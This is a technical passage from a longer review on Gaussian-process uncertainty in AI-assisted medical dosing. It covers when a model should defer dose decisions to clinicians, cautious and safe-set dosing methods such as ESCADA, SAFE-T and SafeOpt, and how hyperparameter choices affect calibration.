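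The covariance can change the decision. For the patient in the table whose doses are close together, the expected advantage is 0.5, the standard deviation at each dose is 1 and the correlation is 0.9. The variance of the advantage is therefore 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2, and the AI's dose is better with a probability of 87%. Treating the two doses as independent increases the variance to 2, which lowers that probability to 64% and raises the apparent chance of serious harm from 1% to 24%. A correlation of 0.9 is not extreme. Before any data are observed, a squared exponential kernel gives that correlation to two doses 0.46 length-scales apart for the same patient.

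Assuming that the outcomes at the two doses are independent can also understate the uncertainty in their difference. Suppose the only past patient had the same characteristics as the current one and received a dose midway between the two, one length-scale from each. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the outcomes at the two doses have a correlation of −0.3. The past patient's outcome constrains the middle of the curve, so if the curve is higher at one dose, it tends to be lower at the other.

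Joint predictions are needed for other decisions besides dosing. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) analyses several kinds of decision problem, including the multi-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. In each of them, good decisions require an accurate account of how the errors for different options are related, as well as accurate predictions for each option. A hospital that checks only whether a GP's intervals are right at each dose could therefore miss a fault that affects the choice between doses.

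The 87% chance concerns the average outcome among patients with the same records. The chance that this particular patient would do better on the AI's dose also depends on noise. If the noise variance is 0.9 and the noise is independent under the two doses, the chance falls to 64%. If the noise is identical under both doses, it stays at 87%. Records can't show which is true, because no patient receives both doses. The difference matters for any limit on the chance that a particular patient comes to harm, but not for choosing the dose with the better expected outcome, because the noise averages out.

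*Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models* (Jesson et al., 2020) divides the variance of the estimated difference between two treatments into a part from noise and a part from uncertainty about the model. Its method withholds a recommendation when the model part is large. On standard test problems, this worked better than excluding patients by propensity score, the probability that a patient with given characteristics receives a treatment. For a rare type of patient, a propensity score of 50% might come from only two past cases, one on each treatment. The model part of the variance would be large for such a patient, even though the score suggests that both treatments are well represented.

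Jesson and colleagues used neural networks, but a GP can supply the same quantity. It is more useful than the posterior variance at a single dose because it describes uncertainty about the difference between doses. However, it leaves out the expected advantage. In the table, deferring when the standard deviation of the advantage exceeds 0.3 would mean accepting the recommendation for the patient with a 54% chance of benefit and deferring for the patient with an 87% chance.

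### A fixed price for deferring

Statisticians have proved which rule is best under some simple assumptions. Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, suppose that every prediction costs its squared error and every deferral costs a fixed amount λ. The aim is to minimise

average squared error from accepted cases + λ × share of cases deferred

where deferred cases count as zero in the first term. Suppose the modeller knows the true average outcome for every kind of patient. The expected squared error of the best prediction is then the conditional variance, the scatter of outcomes around that average. The best rule pays whichever cost is smaller, so it accepts the prediction when the conditional variance is at most λ and defers otherwise.

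The conditional variance in this result is the noise variance, so the result does not support a threshold on the GP's posterior variance. The posterior variance does not appear in the theorem because it is zero for a modeller who already knows the true average. A standard GP has the same noise variance for all patients, so the theorem's rule would either accept everyone or defer everyone.

In practice, a modeller can only estimate the average. If the GP is correct, the expected squared error of its prediction is the predictive variance, which is the noise variance plus the posterior variance. With a fixed penalty λ for deferring, the rule should therefore compare the predictive variance with λ. Suppose λ is 0.5, the noise variance is 0.1, and a patient unlike any other has a posterior variance of 1. A rule that uses only the noise variance accepts the prediction, even though its expected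 squared error is 1.1, more than twice the penalty for deferring.

Denis and colleagues give an exact formula for how much worse a practical rule does than the ideal one. The first term counts the cases on which the two rules disagree, each weighted by how far its noise variance is from λ. The second sums the squared error in the estimated average outcome over the accepted cases. A perfect estimate of the noise variance would remove only the first term. With 67 patients and 12 variables, as in the lung data, the error in the estimated average is likely to be the larger problem.

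When the noise variance differs between patients, it has to be estimated. A rare patient may have only three similar past patients whose outcomes happen to agree, which makes the estimated noise close to zero. *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing* (Noskov, Fishkov and Panov, 2023) therefore accepts a prediction only if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the noise variance is λ or more. Suppose the method averages over all past patients within a fixed distance and the test uses a 5% level. With 200 such patients, the estimated noise variance must be below 0.84λ. The limit falls to 0.67λ with 50 patients and 0.26λ with ten, and with five or fewer the rule always defers. The formula is a large-sample approximation, so the figures for small numbers are rough. The test uses a sample of real patients, unlike a t-test on simulated draws, so scarce data rightly make the rule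 more cautious.

Few hospitals could put a number on λ, but Denis and colleagues also consider letting the user fix the share of cases to defer instead. If clinicians have time to review 20% of cases, the hospital computes the variance for a sample of patients and sets the threshold so that 20% of them are above it. This doesn't require outcomes, so the sample can include patients who are still in treatment. With 1,000 patients, the true share deferred will usually be within 2.5 percentage points of the target, but with 67 it could easily be ten points off. Fixing the share deferred controls the clinicians' workload, but not the harm to patients. If the AI's dose is unsafe for half of all patients, deferring 20% of cases still means accepting the AI's dose for the other 80%.

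### The clinician's loss and the cost of asking

A fixed price for deferring implies that the clinician does equally well on every patient. In learning to defer, a branch of machine learning in which a model learns when to pass a case to someone else, the price depends on the case. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral*, set the cost of deferring equal to the expert's own loss plus a base cost for asking. The best rule then defers when

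AI's expected loss > clinician's expected loss + cost of asking

Suppose the loss for a warfarin patient is the squared difference, in milligrams, between the first dose and the patient's eventual stable dose, and asking the clinician adds a penalty of 0.02. For a routine patient, the AI's expected loss is 0.09 and the clinician's is 0.04. Deferring brings the total to 0.06, which is lower than the AI's, so the AI defers. For a patient with an unusual combination of medicines, the AI's expected loss is 0.25 and the clinician's is 0.36. Deferring would bring the total to 0.38, so the AI's dose stands, even though the AI is less certain about this patient than about the routine one.

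No threshold on the AI's uncertainty assigns both patients correctly. A threshold of 0.15 assigns both incorrectly, for a total loss of 0.09 + 0.38 = 0.47. Always using the AI would give a total loss of 0.34 and always asking the clinician 0.44, so the hospital would do better with no deferral rule than with this one. Choosing the AI or the clinician for each patient, whichever has the lower loss, gives 0.31. The example is extreme, but the pattern is plausible, because the patients who are hard for a model are often hard for clinicians too.

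The comparison also shows when a variance threshold is correct. Patients with identical records settle on different doses, and if neither the AI nor the clinician can predict any of this scatter, it adds the same amount to both their losses and cancels. The AI should then defer when its posterior variance exceeds the clinician's squared error about the average patient of this kind plus the penalty for asking. If that error is 0.20 for every type of patient and the penalty is 0.02, the best rule is to defer when the posterior variance is above 0.22. So a threshold on posterior variance is right when the clinician is equally accurate about every type of patient and has no information beyond the record. If the clinician's total loss is constant instead, the threshold should be on predictive variance. Constant total loss requires the clinician to predict well even where patients with identical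 records differ widely.

Neither describes a real clinician very well, but for warfarin a hospital can estimate its clinicians' errors from its records. These contain both the starting dose the clinician chose and the dose on which the patient settled, so a second model can predict the clinician's squared error from the patient's characteristics. Mao and colleagues develop methods for learning the predictor and the deferral rule together, and others for adding a deferral rule to an existing predictor, which would suit a hospital that can't retrain a purchased system. They also allow several experts with different costs, such as a ward doctor and a specialist pharmacist.

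In radiotherapy, patients do not settle on a stable dose, so a hospital cannot estimate the clinician's loss this way. The GP can predict the outcome of the clinician's dose, but a clinician who notices something the record omits may do better than the GP predicts.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

Where the hospital cannot estimate both losses, the joint probability that the AI's dose is better is the best substitute, and the costs of the two possible mistakes determine the threshold. Let w be the cost of using the AI's dose when the clinician's was better, and m the cost of keeping the clinician's dose when the AI's was better. The AI's dose has the lower expected cost when its probability of being better is above

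w / (w + m)

If wrongly replacing the clinician's dose is as bad as wrongly keeping it, the threshold for using the AI's dose is a 50% chance of benefit. If wrongly replacing it is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%. The patient with an 87% chance of benefit then gets the AI's dose, but a system that treated the doses as independent would calculate a 64% chance and defer.

Gutman and colleagues defer unless the interval for the treatment effect excludes zero. For a GP, this is the same rule in another form. A 95% interval lies entirely above zero only when the AI's dose has at least a 97.5% chance of being better. That threshold would make sense if wrongly changing the dose were 39 times as bad as wrongly keeping it. A 60% interval corresponds to the 80% threshold. Gutman and colleagues point out that the level need not be 95%, and advise trying several to see how many patients the rule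 defers and how the estimated outcomes change.

The formula assumes that all mistakes of a given kind are equally bad. If the AI's dose has an expected advantage of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02, it has a 99% chance of being better, but the patient gains almost nothing. If the advantage is 1 with a standard deviation of 2, that chance is only 69%, but the expected gain is twenty times as large, and the patient has a 16% chance of ending up worse off by more than 1. A hospital should therefore set a separate limit on the chance of serious harm.

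A limit on the posterior variance at the AI's dose is still useful as an additional condition, because a probability threshold, like the lung system's test, can accept an unfamiliar dose when the clinician's dose has a poor predicted outcome. Suppose the clinician's dose has a predicted outcome of −1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the AI recommends a dose far from any in the data, with a predicted outcome of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The AI's dose then has an 83% probability of being better, which passes the 80% threshold.

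Gutman and colleagues guard against this problem by also deferring whenever similar past patients almost always received the same treatment. In their study of diuretics, they required a propensity score between 0.21 and 0.90, which excluded 69 of 530 hospital stays in the test data. They had simplified the dose decision to two options, lowering it or not. With a continuous dose, very few past patients will have received exactly the recommended amount, so the GP's variance serves this purpose instead.

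### Policies that abstain or return several doses

All these rules predict outcomes first and then decide, but *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns the decision directly. The method starts from a set of candidate policies, such as small decision trees that assign each patient to one of two treatments. It uses half the data to find the policy with the best estimated outcomes and all others that do nearly as well. It considers abstaining only for patients on whom a nearly optimal policy disagrees with the best one, and then uses the other half of the data to choose among the resulting policies.

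Abstaining is scored as the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus. With outcomes between 0 and 1 and a bonus of 0.05, abstaining scores higher than either treatment whenever their expected outcomes differ by less than 0.10. With the bonus, the method's shortfall from the best policy in the set shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of patients n grows. Without it, the guaranteed rate is only 1/√n, because choosing correctly between treatments with similar expected outcomes takes the most data. In medicine, a fixed bonus is a weak measure of the value of deferring because it assumes that whoever takes over beats a coin toss by the same amount for every patient. A good clinician may beat it by far more for some patients than for others, and the learning-to-defer criterion allows for this variation.

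Sawarni and colleagues also show how to use a significance test properly. Where their method abstains, they use the existing treatment policy. They then estimate the improvement over that policy on held-out patients, and adopt the new policy only if a lower confidence limit for the improvement is above zero. The sample size is the number of patients, so running the computer for longer can't make the result significant. In simulations, the procedure kept the rate of false improvements at or below 5%. With at least 1,000 patients, it improved on the existing policy more often than the alternatives did. The lung system had only 67 patients, and in the simulations a simpler method without abstention did better with 500 or fewer.

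Abstention can also give some protection against response shift, which leaves the posterior variance unchanged. Suppose outcomes may have shifted by up to a given amount since the data were collected. Sawarni and colleagues prove that planning for the worst case is then equivalent to setting the bonus at half that amount. If outcomes may have shifted by up to 0.10, the bonus is 0.05, and the policy should abstain when the treatments differ by less than 0.10. The hospital has to guess the size of the shift. Their proof covers two treatments and represents abstention as a random choice between them, and they leave continuous doses as an open problem.

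Deferring the whole decision also discards useful information when the model can rule out some doses but not choose among the rest. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) proposes methods that return a set of treatments instead. One of the methods computes an interval for the expected outcome of each treatment, finds the highest lower limit, and keeps every treatment whose upper limit is at least that high. Suppose the intervals are 0.1 to 0.4 for a low dose, 0.5 to 0.9 for a medium dose and 0.4 to 1.0 for a high dose. The highest lower limit is 0.5, so the method drops the low dose and leaves the clinician to choose between the other two. If the intervals are valid, the set contains a best treatment at least as often as the chosen confidence level requires.

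A method can easily meet that guarantee by returning sets too large to be useful. In a simulation with four treatments, intervals from a random forest produced sets that always contained a best treatment but averaged 2.64 treatments each. Intervals from a simpler regression model produced sets that averaged 1.62 treatments and still included a best one 97% of the time. A GP could supply the intervals, but the method treats each dose separately and so loses the benefit of comparing doses jointly. If the standard deviation is 1 at each of two doses, separate 95% intervals rule out the worse dose only when the expected outcomes differ by more than 3.92. If the correlation between the two doses' outcomes is 0.9, a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero when the expected outcomes differ by more than about 0.88.

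Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues applied a related method to 18,538 cycles of ovarian stimulation for in-vitro fertilisation, with six levels of hormone dose and the number of follicles as the outcome. For most patients, the method suggested a set of several doses. As the researchers made it more selective, it removed high doses and consistently kept the middle ones. The clinician could then pick the lowest dose in the set to reduce the risk of overstimulating the ovaries, which the outcome did not measure. A rule that either gave one dose or deferred completely would not have helped with that choice.

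When there are only two options, returning both is the same as deferring to the clinician. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues tested several methods on trauma care data, where the decision was whether to give a massive transfusion. Their preferred method deferred for 15% of test patients. Estimated patient survival under each method was close to what clinicians had achieved on their own.

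## What do other dosing methods do when the model is uncertain?

The main alternative to deferring an uncertain case to a clinician is to let the system decide but make the dose more cautious. The system can penalise doses whose outcomes are uncertain, or it can consider only doses that it calculates to be safe. Like deferral, both approaches rely on the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates. The second also has mathematical safety guarantees, but these require information about the patient that nobody has.

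### Penalising uncertain doses

Shvechikov and Riabenko recommend the dose with the highest value of

posterior mean − s × posterior standard deviation

The number s sets the size of the penalty. In most of the simulations, s was 1.645, so the true average outcome has a 95% chance of exceeding the score under the GP.

Suppose two past patients had the same characteristics as the current one. One took 4 mg and had an average outcome (0), and the other took 6 mg and had an outcome 1 unit better. The length-scale for dose is 2 mg, the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1.

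| Dose | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus 1.645 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 mg | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 6.0 mg | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 6.1 mg | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 6.6 mg | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 8.0 mg | 0.69 | 0.78 | −0.59 |

The best predicted outcome is at 6.6 mg, more than either past patient took. The penalty moves the choice to 6.1 mg, close to the dose that worked before. With a very large s, the method would choose the dose with the smallest variance, no matter how poor its predicted outcome.

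Shvechikov and Riabenko justify the penalty with a choice between two drugs. One cures 99% of patients and disables 1%, while the other cures 85% and does nothing for the rest. If a cure scores 100 and a disability −1,000, the first drug has the higher average, 89 against 85, yet many people would prefer the second. The first drug is risky because its outcomes vary widely, but a standard GP assumes the same variation for every treatment. The penalty reflects only a lack of data, so once many patients have taken both drugs, the posterior variance is close to zero for each and the rule picks the first.

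In the simulations, a strong penalty always helped when the sample was very small. The results also depended heavily on how past patients' doses had been chosen. With 100 simulated patients on random doses, the rule scored 4.46 and the best competing method scored 2.19, while perfect dosing would score 8. Shvechikov and Riabenko then kept the same response to treatment but had simulated doctors choose doses near the best one for each patient. The rule's score fell to −0.45, while the competing method scored 2.43. Based on the formulas that generated the data, the doctors' own doses would score between 1 and 3, so the rule did worse than the doctors whose dosing data it had learned from.

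Good doctors rarely give bad doses, so the GP had too little data to model the response to them. A larger penalty reduced the problem by keeping recommendations closer to the doctors' doses. Shvechikov and Riabenko therefore suggest that, with hospital records, s should depend on how good users think past practice was. If past practice was poor, a large penalty will reproduce it.

### Holding glucose at a target

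Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high and too much can make it dangerously low, so the goal is a target level rather than the largest effect. *ESCADA* (Demirel, Celik and Tekin, 2021) presents a method for this kind of task. The method aims for a glucose level of 112.5 mg/dl two and a half hours after a meal, and counts a dose as safe if the level stays between 70 and 180 mg/dl.

ESCADA starts from doses assumed to be safe, which come from the simple dose calculators that many patients with diabetes already use. It adds a new dose to the safe set only if the GP's interval at a known safe dose, widened at both ends by the most that glucose could change between the two doses, still lies within the limits. Suppose the interval at 4 units of insulin is 130 to 150, and glucose can change by at most 20 per unit. At 5 units the widened interval is 110 to 170, so that dose joins the safe set.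 At 6 units it is 90 to 190, which goes above the upper limit, so that dose is excluded. The calculation allows for glucose rising with more insulin, even though more insulin should lower it, because the method limits the size of the change but doesn't use its known direction.

Among the safe doses whose intervals include the target, ESCADA picks the one with the mean closest to it. If no safe dose qualifies, it gives the one with the widest interval in order to learn more. The patient then gets the safe dose the GP is least certain about, which is the reverse of what the lower-confidence rule would do.

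Demirel and colleagues tested the method on 30 virtual patients in a diabetes simulator, with 30 meals per patient and 15 doses per meal. They compared it with the calculators and with GP-UCB, a standard algorithm that picks the option with the highest mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. GP-UCB maximises a reward, so they had to convert distance from the target into one. They tried three formulas, and the table shows the results for the best.

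| Meals | Method | Average glucose (mg/dl) | Above 180 | Below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meal repeated | Standard calculator | 144.0 | 14.3% | 6.1% |
| Same meal repeated | Calculator tuned to each patient | 123.7 | 0% | 0.2% |
| Same meal repeated | ESCADA without the safe set | 121.7 | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| Same meal repeated | ESCADA, starting from the standard calculator | 122.2 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
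| Same meal repeated | ESCADA, starting from the tuned calculator | 116.1 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Thirty meals in rotation | GP-UCB | 111.0 | 2.2% | 6.5% |
| Thirty meals in rotation | ESCADA without the safe set | 113.7 | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Thirty meals in rotation | ESCADA | 116.9 | 0.6% | 0.05% |

ESCADA was much safer than the standard calculator, even though some of the starting doses were unsafe. Tuning the calculator by hand for each patient improved safety about as much as ESCADA did. When ESCADA started from a tuned calculator, its main benefit was bringing glucose closer to the target.

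ESCADA's large advantage over GP-UCB comes mostly from aiming at a target instead of maximising a reward. When meals rotated, so that data from one meal informed the next, ESCADA was nearly as safe without its safe set. The safe set mattered more when the same meal was repeated and the GP had less data.

Demirel and colleagues also tested a clinician, a hospital dietician, who saw 20 past records for each of five virtual adults and recommended doses for 20 new meals. The clinician did slightly worse than the calculator, and ESCADA, with the same records, did much better than both. This was one person working from tables of numbers, without a patient to question, so it is weak evidence about clinicians in general. But it suggests that deferring to a clinician would be a poor fallback for this task.

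### Choosing doses in a trial

Dosing under uncertainty is harder in early trials of a new drug because nobody yet knows which doses are toxic. Many trials use the "3+3" rule, which gives rising doses to groups of three participants and stops when too many have a toxic reaction. *Safe Exploration in Dose Finding Clinical Trials with Heterogeneous Participants* (Chien, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024) proposes a replacement called SAFE-T. It fits one GP model to toxicity and another to benefit, and lets subgroups such as men and women have different but related curves.

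SAFE-T gives the first few participants the lowest dose. After that it considers only doses that the subgroup has already tried, plus the next one up, and requires each to satisfy

mean + ν × standard deviation ≤ toxicity limit

Both sides are on a transformed scale where 0 means a 50% chance of toxicity. The multiplier ν grows with the number of participants because every one of them has to be safe. It is about 3.1 for 51 participants, three of them on the starting dose, and a 5% chance of any unsafe dose. If the limit is a 30% chance of toxicity, or −0.52 on this scale, a dose with a mean of −1.5 (about a 7% chance) passes if its standard deviation is 0.3 and fails if it is 0.5. SAFE-T first moves up through the permitted doses and later picks among them for benefit. If no dose passes, participants get the lowest dose, and the trial stops after a set number of such cases.

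Chien and colleagues ran SAFE-T on 18 invented scenarios with 51 participants in two subgroups. Compared with 3+3 and two model-based methods, it gave the fewest unsafe doses, or about as few as the best method, in 16 scenarios. It did equally well at recommending an accurate final dose. In a scenario where every dose was toxic, the stopping rule spared the remaining participants from toxic doses. The 3+3 rule was sometimes safer, but it often stopped too early to find a good dose.

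SAFE-T's guarantee assumes that the true toxicity curves are random draws from the GP's prior distribution. Chien and colleagues deliberately built their scenarios differently, so the guarantee did not apply. When they let SAFE-T choose from a continuous range of doses, it gave unsafe doses at most 6% of the time in two of four scenarios. In the other two, three of the four subgroups received unsafe doses 21% to 26% of the time.

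### The guarantee and the roughness of the curve

A patient's response curve is fixed, even though nobody knows it. Many methods, including ESCADA, therefore use a different kind of proof that treats the curve as fixed and only the noise as random. The proof draws a band of β posterior standard deviations on either side of the posterior mean. It shows that, with a chosen probability, the curve lies within the band at every dose throughout treatment. For this to hold,

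β = RKHS norm of the curve + a term for noise and the doses tried so far

A computer can calculate the second term if it has a limit on the noise, but the first is difficult. An RKHS (reproducing kernel Hilbert space) is roughly the set of curves that one can build by adding copies of the kernel's bump, with any heights and centres. The norm is a single number for how large and how rough such a curve is, relative to the kernel. With a squared exponential kernel and a prior variance of 1, a curve that rises from −1 to 1 over one length-scale has a norm of at least 2.3, and a curve that makes the same rise over a quarter of a length-scale has a norm of at least 8.1.

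The proof needs an upper limit on the norm, but observations can give only a lower one, because the curve might have a sharp peak between the doses that have been tried. A doctor may know roughly how far a unit of insulin lowers glucose, but that is a slope, not an upper limit on the norm. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found no way to get an upper limit from realistic knowledge of this kind. Assuming that some limit exists is mild, as Demirel and colleagues say, but the algorithm needs a specific value for it.

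The older proofs also give bands too wide to use. For 15 doses and a 5% chance of failure, the formula in ESCADA's proof gives a band of more than 200 standard deviations on each side, even if the term for how much can be learned from the data is as low as 1. Programmers have therefore replaced β with a convenient constant, usually 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues found such shortcuts in every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of. SafeOpt is a widely used algorithm from 2015 that searches for the best setting while trying only those it calculates to be safe. Its uses include adjusting deep brain stimulation automatically.

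To test the shortcut, they generated 100 curves with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 sets of noisy data from each. The GP had the correct kernel and length-scale, whereas a hospital would have to estimate them from a few patients. With β fixed at 2, the curve left the band at one or more points in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation between curves was 3,882, so the failure rate varied widely from one curve to another.

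Fiedler and colleagues then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such curve. With β fixed at 2, it tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. With the proper formula and the true norm of 10, it had no unsafe runs. With a norm of 2.5, it had 1,338, although the formula was supposed to allow no more than about 100. If the norm is guessed too high, the band may become so wide that the algorithm can't show any new setting to be safe.

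### Two repairs

Fiedler and colleagues propose taking the GP out of the safety calculation, in a method that *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) summarises for engineers. The method needs limits on the slope of the dose-response curve and on the noise. Suppose a patient's glucose was 140 after 4 units of insulin, noise can account for at most 15, and each extra unit lowers glucose by at most 25. After 6 units, glucose should be at least 140 − 15 − 50 = 75, so that dose is safe from low glucose. After 7 units it could be 50, which is too low. The GP still helps to choose among the safe doses, but an error in its variance can no longer make an unsafe dose look safe.

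If the limits on noise and slope are both right, this guarantee is certain, not just probable. A clinician can also understand these limits, unlike the RKHS norm. But a firm limit on noise is hard to defend for a patient who may miscount carbohydrates or go for a run. Fiedler and colleagues say users must judge the assumptions case by case, and suggest taking the slope limit from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. The method assumes the curve stays the same, so a dose that was safe yesterday could be unsafe after the patient's response shifts.

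The other fix still uses the norm but estimates it from the observations. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) generate 1,000 random curves that fit the observations and take a value near the largest of their norms as the estimate. The estimate was too low for only two of 200 test curves. In another test, where the true norm was 5, SafeOpt made unsafe choices when given a norm of 1 and failed to find the best setting in time when given 25. The new method avoided both problems.

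This guarantee assumes that the norm of the true curve comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random curves. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this puts a prior on the curve, which makes their assumption similar to the one behind SAFE-T. The guarantee doesn't cover a patient whose response is rougher than the random curves. Tokmak and colleagues also object that a slope limit is about as hard to know as the norm. That may be true of the robots they tested their method on, but pharmacologists usually have at least some evidence about the slope for an established drug.

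### Treatment policies in 2026

The 2026 paper *Bayesian optimization on amortized search space* studies how to choose each new dosage for a patient from daily feedback, without measuring the drug's concentration in the blood. It compares a GP with the standard approach, which starts from a model of how the body handles the drug and adjusts it to the patient. Both begin with two days of nearly random dosing schedules, followed by a day on the average prescription. That is a reasonable way to learn quickly, but a cautious clinician might not agree to it for a drug with a narrow therapeutic index.

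Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, consider sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their system decides how much treatment to give and when to check the patient next. The patient may deteriorate between checks, so the system's safety margin needs to grow with the wait. They suggest a GP as a convenient way to set the margin, but an adaptive margin made training unstable, so their experiments used a constant one.

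In a simulator based on one patient's records, the best version of the system kept the patient within the safety limit in every run. The same learning algorithm with evenly spaced checks did so in 0.6% of runs. This result supports flexible timing of checks but does not test the GP, because the margin did not depend on the GP.

### Combining caution with deferral

A cautious rule always produces a dose, so it suits decisions that patients make alone, such as how much insulin to take before dinner. Deferral helps only when a clinician is available and likely to choose a better dose than the model. In radiotherapy, a physician has to approve the dose anyway, so deferring adds little work.

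Cautious dosing fails when a patient is very different from past patients, which is when deferral works best. Suppose the lower-confidence rule must choose a dose for a new patient who is three length-scales away, in age and kidney function, from the two past patients on 4 mg and 6 mg. Every dose now has a posterior standard deviation of almost exactly 1, so the penalty is practically the same for all of them. The rule goes back to 6.6 mg, the dose with the highest mean, although that mean is now only 0.01. The penalty can steer the rule away from unfamiliar doses when the patient resembles past ones, but it can't make any dose a cautious choice for a patient who doesn't. A threshold on posterior variance would defer this case to a clinician.

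Restricting doses to a safe set can still cause harm if the starting doses are unsafe or the assumed limits are wrong. A deferral rule can accept a harmful dose when the prediction is wrong but the variance is small. It can also pass the case to a clinician who makes a worse choice.

The simplest way to combine cautious dosing with deferral is to have the system choose the dose with the highest lower bound and defer if that bound is below a set minimum. If the minimum is 0, the familiar patient gets 6.1 mg, which has a lower bound of 0.39. The unfamiliar patient's highest lower bound is −1.63, so the clinician decides. SAFE-T has a similar stopping rule, which returns the decision to the investigators when no dose passes the safety test.

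When the clinician has already proposed a dose, the system can apply the penalty to each alternative's predicted advantage over that dose. It then keeps the clinician's dose unless another is sufficiently likely to be better, with a threshold of 95% when s = 1.645. For a patient at home, the default could instead be a dose that has already proved safe.

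## How accurate is the stated uncertainty when there are few patients?

Deferral rules, dose penalties and safe sets all use the GP's variance, which depends on hyperparameters that modellers usually estimate from the same patients. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) reports that the method of selecting these hyperparameters strongly affects whether GP intervals are calibrated. With only a few dozen patients, the estimates can be badly wrong, and a change in the length-scale alone can turn a rule that seldom defers into one that almost always does.

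### Twelve variables and one length-scale

The lung radiotherapy system uses 12 variables. If each is scaled from 0 to 1, and the variables are independent and evenly spread, the squared difference between two random patients averages 1/6 on each variable, so their squared distance averages 2. *A survey on high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling with application to Bayesian optimization* (2021) gives a formula for the standard deviation of the squared distance, which here is only 0.68, so hardly any two patients are close together.

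When every length-scale is ℓ, the squared exponential kernel gives two patients at the average distance a similarity of exp(−1/ℓ²). This is 0.37 if ℓ is 1, but only 0.000015 if ℓ is 0.3. The model therefore uses one patient's data to make predictions for the other when ℓ is 1, but barely does so when ℓ is 0.3.

With 67 such patients, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the posterior variance for a typical new patient is roughly 0.2 when the length-scales are 1 and above 0.99 when they are 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would therefore accept nearly every recommendation in the first case and defer nearly every one in the second. Neither length-scale is unreasonable. Correlations between real clinical variables bring patients closer together, but the variance remains very sensitive to the length-scale.

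### Estimating the length-scale

The marginal likelihood is meant to determine the length-scale, but each pair of patients provides little evidence about it. Suppose two patients at the average distance both have outcomes 1 unit above average. Their marginal likelihood is 1.3 times as high with a length-scale of 1 as with 0.3. If one outcome is 1 unit above average and the other 1 unit below, it is 1.5 times as high with 0.3 as with 1. Sixty-seven patients form 2,211 pairs, so the evidence accumulates. But a model with a separate length-scale for each variable has to estimate 12 length-scales, the prior variance and the noise variance.

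The software may also fail to find the best values. It usually starts with a guess for the length-scales and adjusts them in whichever direction raises the likelihood. If the starting length-scales are too short, small adjustments barely change the likelihood. In the 12-variable example, raising the length-scale from 0.3 to 0.33 raises the typical similarity from 0.000015 to 0.0001, which is still close to zero. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) shows that the length-scale can then stay at its starting value. (Bayesian optimization uses a GP to search for the best setting of a process when each test takes a lot of time or money.) A hospital's rule could defer almost every patient because the software's default starting length-scale was too short.

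One remedy is a prior distribution that favours longer length-scales when there are more variables. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (2024) makes them grow with the square root of the number of variables. A length-scale of 0.3 for one variable becomes 1.04 for twelve, which keeps the similarity between two patients at the average distance at 0.40. The method assumes that the function is simple enough to model over the whole range of inputs. A wrong assumption wastes some trials in optimization, but in a deferral rule it lowers the stated uncertainty for every patient, so the modeller's prior could largely determine how many cases reach the clinician.

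A length-scale that is too short or too long can cause trouble. *GPRidge* (2026), which uses GPs to find the energy barriers of chemical reactions, reports both problems. When the length-scale became too short, the variance stayed at its prior value, so the method treated near-duplicates of known molecular shapes as informative. When it became too long, the variance collapsed and the search moved to a false barrier with a confident but wrong prediction. *GPRidge* therefore uses a prior that penalises drift in either direction. A chemist can expose a false barrier by calculating the true energy there, but a hospital cannot check the outcome of a dose that the patient did not receive.

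### Overconfidence with the squared exponential kernel

Hadji and Szabó (2019), in *Can We Trust Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification from Gaussian Process Priors*, proved that with the squared exponential kernel, maximum likelihood tends to err towards making the GP too smooth, and so overconfident. They studied the credible set, a region around the posterior mean that contains the true function with 95% probability according to the GP. For a large class of functions, the actual probability that this region contains the true function falls towards zero as the data increase.

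When the smoothness of the function is unknown, no method can produce uncertainty regions that are both as small as possible and reliable for every function. Some failures are therefore unavoidable, and they are worrying because they also occur for ordinary functions.

The proof writes the true function as a sum of waves of increasing frequency, each with its own coefficient. In a slightly simplified version of the kernel, the prior variance of the i-th coefficient is e^(−i/a)/a. The scale parameter a rises as the length-scale falls. If n measures the amount of data, then:

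posterior variance of the i-th coefficient = 1 / (a e^(i/a) + n)

At low frequencies n dominates, and the data determine the coefficient. Beyond about i = a ln(n/a), the exponential dominates, and the GP estimates the coefficient as almost zero with almost no uncertainty, whatever the data. In the functions Hadji and Szabó consider, the coefficients shrink much more slowly, in proportion to a power of i, so the GP leaves out more fine detail than its variance allows for.

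Suppose n is 1,000, the fitted a is 1 and the true coefficients are i^(−3/2). The coefficients' posterior variances add up to 0.006, but the expected squared error is about 0.014. A larger a would include more of the detail, but maximum likelihood tends to give a value that is too small. As n grows, the error from the missing detail becomes at least about √(ln n) times the size of the credible set, so enlarging the set by a fixed factor, such as two or three, is eventually not enough.

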